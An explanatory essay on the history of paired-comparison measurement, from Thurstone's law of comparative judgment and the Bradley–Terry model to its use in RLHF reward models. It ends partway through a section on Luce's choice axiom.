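# Paired comparisons before RLHF: Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and wiki surveys, and the assumptions they passed on

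## What a paired comparison is and how it trains an AI model

A paired comparison is a judgment in which a person looks at two items and says which one has more of some quality, or simply which one is better. The items can be almost anything, such as two lifted weights, two samples of handwriting, two proposals for a city's parks, or two answers from a chatbot. The person comparing them is called the judge, though survey researchers usually say respondent, and AI companies say annotator when they pay people to label a model's answers. A single comparison carries very little information, but a few hundred, spread over enough different pairs, let a statistician give every item a score on one line, called the latent scale. The gap between two scores predicts how often judges will choose one item over the other.

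Psychologists have used paired comparisons since the 1920s, and since about 2010 some public bodies have asked residents to make them on websites. In 2017 AI researchers used them to train deep neural networks, by a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Why ask for a comparison

The obvious alternative is to show people one item at a time and ask them to rate it from 1 to 5, but one person's 3 is another person's 4. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting rate 150 paintings and, after a two-day rest, compare pairs of the same paintings. Although the specialists studied reference paintings for each level of the scale before rating, their individual average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Each specialist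 saw only one of three kinds of painting, so some of the spread may come from the paintings, but the gap between 10% and 81% is hard to explain that way.

A harsh judge and a generous one can both prefer the same painting without agreeing on what a rating of 4 means. Zhao and colleagues had specialists rate paintings and then compare them in pairs, and turned each specialist's answers into rankings. The specialists' rankings agreed more closely when built from comparisons than from ratings, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement. The specialists were already familiar with the paintings when they compared them, which may have increased agreement a little.

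An older experiment supports this. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had 100 people do each of seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site. Some people gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the questions in pairs and picked the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which was higher. For city distances, 46% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement, and the rates were nearly equal, at 31% and 29%. If people compared two things by silently scoring each and subtracting, the converted comparisons should be as accurate as the direct ones. For distances and areas they were less accurate, so Shah and colleagues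 conclude that people do not compare that way.

Comparisons have drawbacks too. Each one yields a single bit, which of two items was chosen, so it takes many to build a scale. In the painting study, the specialists spent about 7 hours on ratings and 108 on comparisons. Comparing one pair took no longer than rating one painting, but each painting had to appear in about two dozen pairs. The people in the 2014 experiment finished faster when comparing, but they only had to answer the questions, not rank a whole collection. Comparisons also don't show how good a painting is in absolute terms. One painting can beat another when both are poor, so Zhao and colleagues had to use some of the ratings to tie their ranking to the 1-to-5 scale.

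Ratings and paired comparisons also don't measure quite the same thing. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same AI responses and found that the preference implied by people's ratings disagreed with their direct choice in 58% of 500 cases. Some of these disagreements must come from ties, since two equally rated responses count as a disagreement whenever the annotator goes on to pick one. But annotators also seemed to attend to different things, rating denser responses higher but favoring accuracy when they saw two responses side by side. The format also affected which training method looked better. A system built on comparisons had a clear lead over one built on ratings when human judges compared responses, but no lead when judges rated them. A developer's choice of format therefore partly determines which responses count as better.

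### RLHF, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The recipe starts with a language model that has already learned from written examples to answer questions rather than just continue the text.

1. The developer takes a prompt, meaning a question or request. Suppose a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking.
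2. The model writes two responses. One is curt and tells the user to practice and stop worrying. The other begins with some sympathy, then suggests one quick run-through and a night's rest.
3. An annotator reads both and chooses one.
4. The developer trains a reward model on many thousands of such choices. This is a second network, usually a copy of the language model with its output changed to a single number. Training adjusts it, by way of a logistic formula, until the responses that annotators chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. It can then score responses that no annotator has ever seen.
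5. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,000 prompts, and the last training step used 31,000. The comparisons are expensive to buy, and Lambert considers a contract of about $500,000 small.

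In practice, annotators in step 3 often choose from a graded scale. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants chose among five options from "A much better" to "B much better". The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other irregular behavior. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, but its developers, like many others, reduced each answer to a win or loss before training the reward model, which removed the information about how strong each preference was.

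The result is also relative, although the word "reward" suggests an absolute score. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use programs to check answers and reward the correct ones. Some methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and in many pipelines another AI model does part of the annotators' work. These last two approaches still depend on a person or an AI model choosing between two responses.

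### Where the method came from

The statistical study of paired comparisons begins with Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. His 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* gave an equation that turns the share of judgments favoring one item into a distance on a scale. Experimenters already had people compare physical quantities such as weights and shades of gray. Thurstone held that the same law covered judgments with no physical quantity to check against, such as the excellence of handwriting and opinions on disputed public issues. In 1928, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* gave the law a deliberately hard test by comparing how much people liked different nationalities. Thurstone later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that the law's unit of measurement was "frankly subjective", but he saw no defect in that because the results can still be checked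 for consistency with one another.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for the same kind of data, using a logistic curve where Thurstone had used a normal one. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats the two models as one family. In both, a person's liking for an item has a part that everyone shares and a part that varies, and the models differ only in the distribution they assume for the varying part. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the Bradley–Terry model to any number of options, with a rule that gives the same result as theirs when there are two. Each option has a weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options.

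Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought paired comparisons into modern AI with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. Their system showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behavior. It fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the program to maximize it, while people continued to compare new clips. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

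They credit the formula for fitting the reward to Bradley and Terry, describe it as a special case of the choice rule of Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard, and liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The way they ask for comparisons follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, in which a program learned from simulated judges' comparisons of its behavior. Their reference list does not include Thurstone, but their method has an indirect link to his work, because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the 2012 paper among those that used his model.

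Christiano and colleagues also gave the traditional reason for using comparisons, observing that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Their experiment on the two formats used scores computed from each task's true reward, so it tested which kind of data is easier for a network to learn from and provides little evidence about people. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games.

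They went beyond the tradition in two ways. Thurstone's scale included only the specimens that judges had compared, whereas a neural network gives a score to any input. They also made the score the program's goal, where it had previously been a finding. Judges could answer that two clips were impossible to compare, but those answers were left out of the data, so the method could not learn from a judge who thought the two clips did not belong on one scale.

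*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces a second history behind RLHF, that of its optimization methods. This history runs from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing a good by its probability, through Bentham's calculus of pleasures and the utility theory of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, to the control theory of the 1950s and 1960s. Control engineers worked on problems with a fixed reward and a clear definition of success, such as using as little energy as possible, but human preferences change over time, depend on context and differ between people. The paper argues that RLHF adopted the optimization methods without the conditions that justified them.

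They separate "assumptions", which a theoretical literature states openly, from "presumptions", which practitioners adopt because the method needs them. The presumptions they list include that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values, that one model can represent many users by pooling their choices, and that the reward remains a sound target when preferences change over time. They raise these as research questions and do not test them. The distinction is useful here because Thurstone openly stated several of the conditions in 1927, as approximations good enough for rough measurement, while people training AI models now adopt them mostly out of habit.

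### Whether wiki surveys belong in the line

All Our Ideas is a website where anyone can set up a pairwise wiki survey, in which respondents choose between two ideas at a time and can add their own. The New York City Mayor's Office used it from October 2010 to gather proposals for a greener city. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes the site and its statistics. The site came seven years before the paper by Christiano and colleagues and asked people the same sort of question, but that alone doesn't show that it influenced RLHF.

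Wiki surveys and RLHF probably developed separately from the same earlier work on paired comparisons, though influence by word of mouth is possible. Christiano and colleagues do not cite wiki surveys, and their method does not need them. Salganik and Levy used Frederick Mosteller's version of Thurstone's model, not Bradley and Terry's. Their reasons for using pairs were different too. People can cast as many or as few votes as they like, the results are hard to rig when the site picks the pairs, and respondents have to set priorities, whereas ratings would let them approve of everything. This makes the wiki survey a good comparison case, since it applies the same kind of scale to opinions without training anything on the result.

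### Five assumptions

Turning a judgment like "this one is better" into a score requires assumptions about the items and the judges. The reward model uses five assumptions from the older models, in their simplest form.

1. Every item has a position on a single scale, so one number is enough to describe how good it is.
2. Only the gap between two scores affects the choice, however alike the two items are and however ambiguous either of them is.
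3. All judges share one ordering of the items, and their disagreements are noise around it.
4. Each judgment is independent of the rest, whatever the judge has just seen and whatever other judges have chosen.
5. The judge already has a preference when the question arrives, and the answer reveals it without changing it.

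## Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

People asked which of two handwriting samples is better sometimes change their answer when asked again a week later. If they were comparing the heaviness of two weights, an experimenter could call one of the answers a mistake, but handwriting has no right answer. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment is an equation that uses these changes to measure how far apart two items seem, since people change their answers most often when the items seem close together and least often when they seem far apart.

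### From a wavering observer to a scale

Each time an observer judges a sample for a quality such as excellence of handwriting, the sample makes an impression of some degree of excellence. Thurstone called whatever happens inside the observer the discriminal process, a deliberately neutral term, because his argument does not depend on whether the process is mental, neural or chemical. The same sample does not always make the same impression. The most common impression fixes the sample's position on the scale, and on other occasions the sample seems somewhat better or worse.

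The discriminal dispersion is the standard deviation of those impressions, and it can differ from sample to sample. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone gave the example of handwriting that is beautiful but unusual, or that is in German script. Such a sample may have a wide dispersion because prejudice, as well as the writing itself, affects the judgment.

Impressions can't be recorded directly, so it isn't obvious what the distance between two of them means. Thurstone defined it with a rule: if we knew how often a given sample produced each impression, we would space the impressions along a line so that their frequencies formed a normal distribution. He held that this assumes nothing, because no scale exists until the rule creates one. That is right for a single sample, since stretching and squeezing the line can make almost any set of frequencies normal. With several samples, the rule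 makes a substantial assumption, because the same spacing has to produce a normal distribution for every sample.

In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone acknowledged the normal curve as the one underlying assumption and wrote that it is "tested for". The test is to calculate the distances from one item, calculate them again from another, and see whether they agree. He had already tried a simpler rule, which made distances inversely proportional to frequencies, but it failed because the distances changed with the item he started from. The normal curve gave nearly constant distances in most of his experiments, though not for every kind of item. He had no systematic comparison with other curves, and he thought that if one favored the normal curve, it would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. He kept the normal curve because it agreed closely with his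 data.

### The equation

Now show the observer two samples together. Each makes an impression, and the observer picks the one whose impression is higher on the scale at that moment. If you could subtract the second impression from the first on every occasion, the differences would form a bell curve of their own, centered on the true gap between the two samples. The observer chooses sample 1 whenever the difference is above zero, so the share of choices for sample 1 equals the share of the curve that lies above zero. The law runs this reasoning backwards, from the share to the gap:

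S1 − S2 = x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

- S1 and S2 are the positions of the two items on the scale.
- x12 is the share of judgments that favor item 1, converted into standard deviations with a table of the normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. Shares below half become negative numbers.
- σ1 and σ2 are the discriminal dispersions of the two items.
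- r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment.

The square root is the standard deviation of the differences. When it is large, the observer's choices are noisy, so a given share of choices implies a larger gap.

An observer in a generous mood may see both samples as better than usual. The two impressions then rise together, and their correlation r is positive. The shared increase cancels out when one impression is subtracted from the other, so the difference varies less. When an unusually fine sample makes its neighbor look worse by contrast, r is negative. Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of gray and slight for complicated things like handwriting and children's drawings.

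The equation also treats any difference above zero as a choice for item 1. Thurstone doubted that this was exactly true for very small differences, but he considered the effect minor and ignored it.

### Why the scale needs inconsistent answers

If an observer always picks A over B and B over C, the choices show the order of the three items but not the distances between them, because B could be close to A or close to C. In the equation, a share of 100% corresponds to an infinite x. If the observer instead picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 55% of the time, the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C, assuming the dispersions are equal and r is the same for both pairs.

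This inconsistency therefore also sets the unit of measurement. Thurstone counted the dispersion of one chosen item as 1 and expressed every distance as a multiple of it. In his study of nationalities he set "American" at zero, but any other nationality would have worked as well. Because the zero is arbitrary, we can say that one gap on the scale is twice as large as another, but not that one item is twice as good as another.

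Near-unanimous pairs are a practical problem for the same reason. In a group of 239 people, 97% and 99% differ by about five people, but x rises from 1.88 to 2.33. Thurstone excluded every share above 97% or below 3%. Trynes (1993) asked 78 New Zealanders to compare 10 crimes, from murder to possession and use of cannabis. So many pairs produced extreme shares that the analysis required a version of the law for incomplete data.

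### The five cases

The equation cannot be solved in its full form. Each pair of items supplies one observed share but also has its own unknown r, so there are always more unknowns than equations. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, each adding an assumption to simplify the one before.

| Case | Who judges | What it adds | The gap S1 − S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, many times per pair | r is the same for all pairs | x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) |
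| II | Many people, once each per pair | Impressions of each item are normal across the group | x12 √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2) |
| III | As in Case II | r is zero | x12 √(σ1² + σ2²) |
| IV | As in Case II | Dispersions differ only a little | 0.707 x12 (σ1 + σ2) |
| V | As in Case II | Dispersions are all equal, and count as 1 | 1.414 x12 |

Case I can be solved with five or more items. Five items make ten pairs, and there are only nine unknowns (four positions, four dispersions and r) because the fifth item supplies the zero and the unit. Case III sets r to zero. Thurstone argued that mood and contrast push r in opposite directions, and that contrast is slight when items are close together, as they are in most of the useful comparisons.

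Case IV replaces the square root with a plain sum, which mattered a great deal to people solving dozens of equations by hand. Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful, and suggested that it would be adequate when one dispersion exceeds another by 10 to 50 percent.

Case V is simpler still, because it converts each share directly into a distance. The educational psychologist Edward Thorndike had already built a handwriting scale this way, without the theory. Thurstone allowed Case V for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) describes three handwriting samples with unequal dispersions, where one gap is 1.5 times as large as the other but judges notice both 71% of the time. Thurstone still used Case V for his studies of nationalities and films, and it is the version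 closest to the reward model's assumptions.

### Checking a scale against its own data

Suppose judges prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. Under Case V:

1. A share of 69% gives x = 0.496.
2. Multiplying by 1.414 puts A 0.70 units above B, and B 0.70 units above C.
3. The gap between A and C should therefore be 1.40 units.
4. Dividing by 1.414 gives x = 0.99, which corresponds to a share of 84%.

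So judges should prefer A to C about 84% of the time, which an experimenter can test. If they prefer A only 70% of the time, the direct comparison puts A 0.74 units above C, hardly farther than A is from B. Three points on a line cannot have those distances, so at least one assumption has failed. The dispersions may be unequal, the items may affect one another, or the judges may be using one quality to compare A with B and another to compare A with C.

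One pair is rarely enough to test Case V. If percentages could simply be added, A would beat C 88% of the time (50 plus 19 plus 19), rather than the 84% that Case V predicts. With 266 judges, chance alone moves a share of 84% by about two points, so one sample could barely distinguish the two. The test is stronger across all the pairs, because 21 items make 210 pairs and Case V has only 20 gaps to adjust to fit them.

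Thurstone later described arriving at the law through this check. While teaching at Chicago, he grew bored with asking students which of two weights was heavier and instead asked them which nationality they would rather associate with or which offense was more serious. He had a full table of the shares and wondered whether a theory could restore the entries if someone erased a few. Correlations between the columns could have filled the gaps, but he thought they would explain nothing. He worked on the problem for many months before finding the equation.

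### How serious is a crime?

Thurstone also published his first application to moral opinion, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, in 1927. He gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offenses and asked them to underline the more serious offense in each, even if they had to guess. He first worked out the offenses' positions on the scale as if all the dispersions were equal, then estimated a separate dispersion for each offense.

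One of his checks compared seduction, which was then a crime, with forgery. Seduction had a position of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The gap is 0.711 and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.753, so x is 0.94, which predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse. The actual share was 82%. The predictions were off by 6 or 7 points for some other pairs and by 8 or 9 for a few. Thurstone considered this as close as 266 people could be expected to get, and he was about right, since chance alone would put a share near one half off by 6 points or more in roughly one sample out of twenty. But he computed the positions and dispersions from the same 171 shares that he tested them on, so the agreement shows that the students' answers fit one scale fairly well, not that the scale can predict pairs nobody has asked about.

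Rape had the highest position on the scale, yet 56% of the students called homicide the more serious when they compared the two directly. This happened because an offense's position depends on its comparisons with all the other offenses, so the direct comparison is only one of many. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be mere unreliability, and with 266 students, 56% is only about two standard errors from an even split.

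A similar reversal has happened since, with a clearer margin. Dębicka, Mazurek and Ostasiewicz (2022), in *Methodological Aspects of Measuring Preferences Using the Rank and Thurstone Scale*, had 219 Polish students compare 10 offenses. When the researchers scaled only five of them, Case V placed child sexual abuse above rape, and 67% of the students agreed in the direct comparison. Adding kidnapping for ransom reversed the order, because 94% of the students considered rape worse than kidnapping and 83% considered child sexual abuse worse, which was enough to change the averages. If Case V fitted the data exactly, adding an offense could not change the order of two others, so a reversal is a sign of misfit. When the researchers added up the students' rankings instead, no subset produced a reversal. The two methods gave the same order for all ten offenses, so the instability affected only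 offenses that were close together.

In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) gave the 171 pairs to 260 college students about seventy years after the original study. The new positions had a correlation of 0.51 with the old ones, a similarity Stone called remarkable. That seems generous, since the old positions account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. Bootlegging was the largest outlier, as one would expect so long after Prohibition. Homicide had replaced rape at the top, and vagrancy was still at the bottom. These changes don't count against Thurstone's law, because the scale describes the opinion of a particular group at a particular time.

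### One judge many times, or many judges once

The law in its original form applies to one person who compares the same pair many times. This is feasible with weights, but with crimes, people would remember their answers, and few would complete hundreds of repetitions. Case II instead uses a few hundred people who each judge every pair once, and treats the differences between them as if they were fluctuations in one person's judgments.

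Thurstone made the normal distribution part of his definition of the scale for one observer, but for a group it is an assumption about people. He thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English compositions. He accepted it for practical purposes, provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features of a sample. In the crime study, he called the step from one observer to 266 "a weak point in the argument" and defended it mainly by noting that the predicted shares matched the observed ones.

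That defense is weaker than it looks. If half a group is certain that A is worse than B and the other half is certain of the opposite, the 50% split puts A and B at the same point on the scale, just as it would if everyone were undecided.

In 1928 Thurstone asked 239 Chicago undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups. He deliberately left the students a mixed group, with Protestants, Catholics, Jews, Black students and many children of immigrants. Case V reproduced the share of students preferring each nationality in a pair with an average error of 3 percentage points. To estimate the noise, he had repeated 21 of the pairs within the same form, and the two shares for a repeated pair differed by 1.9 points on average. He found the accuracy surprising. It is impressive, though the many lopsided pairs lower the average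 error. The scale was nearly six units long, and any scale that places two distant groups far apart will get a near-unanimous share almost right.

The largest errors, averaging 6 points, came from the pairs that included Jews. About 15% of the students were Jewish, and Thurstone noted that prejudice against Jews was common among the others. He suspected that opinions of Jews were more widely spread than opinions of other groups, or even had two separate peaks. He had warned about this sort of split, and the internal check detected it. For any serious study of such preferences, he recommended building a separate scale for each fairly homogeneous group of respondents, then correlating the scales to see how similar the groups were.

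The check can miss a split. In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988), 80 students judged all pairs of 10 crimes, and their pooled answers fitted Thurstone's model very well. But when Borg analyzed the students individually, he found that for 69% of the pooled data, the averages combined distinct subgroups, whose members sorted the crimes into sets and could not compare seriousness between sets. Borg concluded that the crime scales describe a regularity of the population and need not describe how any member of it thinks. The contrast with the nationality study suggests that an internal check can reveal a split over one item while missing a more general difference in how people judge, though the two studies are too different to establish this.

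Thurstone came to see normality across a group as something to test. In *The Measurement of Value* he wrote that one can hardly expect liking for artichokes, oysters or corn bread to be normally distributed, because the distribution depends on who is in the group. He proposed having each person repeat the comparisons and assuming only that a person's own repeated judgments vary normally. The experimenter could then use the resulting scale to see how a group's opinions were distributed, and whether they had one peak or two. This is close to a return to Case I, and it requires far more judgments per person, which may be why it did not become the usual practice.

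### Measuring a change of mind

By about 1930 Thurstone was using the law to detect changes in opinion. In *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes*, he tested 240 high-school students in Mendota, Illinois. The students compared 13 kinds of offender, such as pickpocket, drunkard, gangster and beggar, in all 78 possible pairs, and underlined the one in each pair they thought deserved the more severe punishment. A week later they got free tickets to *Street of Chance*, a film about a gambler, and the next morning they filled in the same form.

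The positions of 12 offenders barely moved, but "gambler" moved a long way toward more serious. Thurstone had picked the film because its likable main character might make the students more lenient, but the opposite happened. He also saw that the change might not be only in their attitudes. Many of the students had probably never heard of high-stakes gambling, and the film may have changed what they understood "gambler" to mean.

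The experiment had no control group, but a second experiment partly makes up for this. In Princeton, Illinois, 254 students filled in the same form before and after *Hide Out*, a film about a college bootlegger, and their judgments of the offenses, including bootlegging, did not change noticeably. Repeating the form was therefore not enough to shift "gambler". It is unknown whether the effect lasted, because Thurstone measured it only once, the morning after the film. The article dates the Mendota showing to May 1929, but Peterson and Thurstone's *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* dates it to May 1930.

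The same book shows how changes in individual comparisons add up to a shift on the scale. In the town of Genoa, 133 children compared 15 nationalities before and after seeing *Four Sons*, a film about a German family in the First World War. Before the film, 66 children preferred Swedes to Germans and 64 preferred Germans. Afterwards, 53 preferred Swedes and 77 preferred Germans. All 14 comparisons that involved Germans moved in their favor, by as many as 13 children, and Germans moved further on the scale than any other nationality.

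In the Mendota data, the scale from the second form was slightly narrower, with a spread 0.95 times that of the first. Thurstone attributed this to boredom. Students who care less about the task answer more randomly, which increases the dispersion, and because the dispersion is the unit of measurement, every distance on the scale shrinks. He stretched the second scale to match the first before comparing them. In the nationality study, however, he had proposed reading a narrow scale as a sign of tolerance, because a group with few strong preferences would also give shares close to 50%. Both readings are reasonable, and we cannot distinguish a judge with mild preferences from one who is not paying attention using the comparisons alone.

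Seventy years later, Linacre (2002), in *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF*, tested the bell curve by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which uses a logistic curve instead, to the shares Thurstone had published from Mendota. The resulting positions were almost linearly related to Thurstone's, and the shift in "gambler" was far too large to be chance. Thurstone had expected only one form of distribution to give a consistent scale, but the two curves were hard to tell apart on these data.

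## The Bradley–Terry model and the reward score

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number, its worth, and predicts that an item will win a comparison in proportion to its share of the pair's combined worth:

P(i beats j) = πi / (πi + πj)

Here πi and πj are the worths of items i and j. An item with a worth of 3 should beat an item with a worth of 1 in three judgments out of four. Thurstone needed a table of the normal curve to get from a share of judgments to a distance, but this formula needs only addition and division. In a slightly different form, it is the usual formula for training reward models.

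### Taste tests and chess tournaments

Ralph Bradley came to the problem through food tasting. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that qualities such as taste and smell have no natural measuring scale, and that people judge them more easily with only a few samples at a time, partly because the senses tire. The 1952 paper with Milton Terry includes a small test of roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Two tasters each compared every pair of diets five times. Their pooled answers gave the diets 8, 12 and 10 wins, which is close to no preference. But the first taster chose diet 1 only once in ten comparisons, and the second chose it seven times in ten. Under Bradley and Terry's test for such disagreement, chance alone would produce a split this large less than 2% of the time.

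Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician best known for set theory, had published the formula nearly a quarter of a century earlier as a way of rating chess players. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) objected that counting wins favors mediocre players. Suppose a champion plays each of n beginners once and beats them all. The beginners also play one another and win (n − 1)/2 games each on average, so when n is large the champion's total is only about twice theirs. Counting also fails when a tournament stops early and some players have played more games than others. Zermelo instead gave each player a strength and looked for the strengths that made the actual results as probable as possible. The journal issue came out in 1928, but a first draft dates from 1919, eight years before Thurstone's law.

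Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the winner, former world champion Emanuel Lasker, wrote to Zermelo in appreciation, but the paper had little influence for decades. Bradley and Terry did not cite it, and neither did Arpad Elo, whose chess rating system is based on the same model.

### Odds, logarithms and Thurstone's curve

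Under the model, the odds that i beats j are πi/πj, so odds multiply along a chain of items. In the earlier example, judges prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, so the odds for each pair are 69 to 31, or 2.23. The model therefore predicts that the odds of A beating C are 2.23 × 2.23, or 4.95, which is a share of 83%. Case V predicted 84%. Even if we knew the first two shares exactly, we would need about 10,000 judgments of A against C to separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

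The predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. If both shares are 90%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that C will beat A 1.2% of the time, and Case V predicts 0.5%. Thurstone excluded shares that extreme from his calculation, so the difference hardly mattered there. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) says that the two fitted models are usually very similar, and Bradley mentions a comparison on tests of typewriter carbon paper that found the same.

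Bradley preferred the logistic version mainly because statisticians had extended it in more ways. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty arguments that lead to it, including one from the playground game of conkers. Perhaps its most useful property is that the items' win totals, together with the list of who met whom, contain all the information in the data about their worth. This property also links the model closely to the Borda count, a voting rule, and that link matters when judges disagree.

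To get the second form of the model, take the logarithm of each worth and call it the score, λ. The chance of winning then depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λi − λj)) = σ(λi − λj)

Here σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, rather than Thurstone's dispersions. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Zermelo did not move to logarithms. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), a short historical note, quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to base any discussion of differences between items on the logarithms, because these lie on a linear scale.

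The logistic curve is also consistent with Thurstone's model of two varying impressions. If the impressions vary independently and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell curve with one tail longer than the other, the difference between them follows a logistic curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply this to AI training by assuming that each response has a fixed true reward, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. Each annotator's choice is then certain, and the randomness comes from which annotator the developer asks. Thurstone's Case II likewise attributes the variation to differences between judges.

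### Fitting the scores

Bradley works through a taste test in which judges made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product but never compared version 3 with version 4.

| Version | Wins | Comparisons | Fitted worth | Score, with version 1 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 251 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 261 | 0.519 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 | 0.229 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 | 0.143 | 0.28 |

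The fitted worths are the ones that make the 372 answers as probable as possible, a method known as maximum likelihood. Any set of worths gives each answer a probability. If the judgments are independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole dataset. The search for the best worths goes like this:

1. Start by giving every version a worth of 0.25.
2. Work out how many wins these worths predict. Version 2 should win half of its 261 comparisons, or 130.5, but it actually won 205.
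3. Multiply each worth by its actual wins divided by its predicted wins, then rescale so that the worths add up to 1. Version 2 rises to 0.41.
4. Repeat until the predicted wins match the actual wins for every version.

Zermelo had already found this procedure. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, shows that every round makes the data more probable under the model. He also shows that the procedure reaches the single set of scores that makes the data most probable, from any starting point, provided that however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

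The fitted worths predict that version 3 would beat version 4 in 62% of comparisons, although no judge saw that pair. The prediction comes from how each did against versions 1 and 2. For versions 1 and 2, which judges did compare, the model predicts 116 wins for version 2, and it won 112. Across all the compared pairs, the errors are no larger than chance would produce. Bradley reports that the model usually fits food and consumer tests well. When it fails, one of the items often has a characteristic that the others lack, and judges may be reacting to that.

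If you double all four worths, every prediction stays the same, because the formula depends only on ratios. On the logarithmic scale, doubling every worth adds 0.69 to every score. The data determine the gaps between scores but not where zero is, so the analyst has to choose a convention. In the table, version 1 is at zero. Zermelo made the chess players' strengths add up to 100, and many statisticians make the scores add up to zero. Any of these is fine, so a negative reward doesn't mean a response is bad.

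The comparisons also have to connect all the items. If judges had compared versions 1 and 2 only with each other, and 3 and 4 only with each other, we could add the same amount, however large, to the scores of 1 and 2 without changing the prediction for either pair. We therefore couldn't learn from the data how the two groups compare.

One-sided results can also leave the model with no best estimate. If versions 2 and 3 won every comparison against versions 1 and 4, doubling the worth of the two winners would always make the data more probable, so the gap would grow without limit. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a best estimate exists exactly when, however you divide the items into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Assuming in advance how widely scores usually vary keeps them finite, even for an item that has won every comparison. But where no comparisons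 link two groups, that assumption alone determines how they compare.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's rule for choosing among any number of options rests on a claim about what happens when some of the options disappear. Let T be the full set of options and S a smaller set taken from it. Luce's choice axiom says that the chance of choosing i from S is:

PS(i) = PT(i) / (the sum of PT(k) over every option k in S)

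Suppose 50% of a café's customers choose soup, 30% choose salad and 20% choose pie, and then the pie runs out. Under the axiom, soup and salad keep their ratio of 5 to 3, so soup will now get 62.5% of the orders and salad 37.5%. If most of the people who wanted pie order salad instead, the axiom is false for this café.

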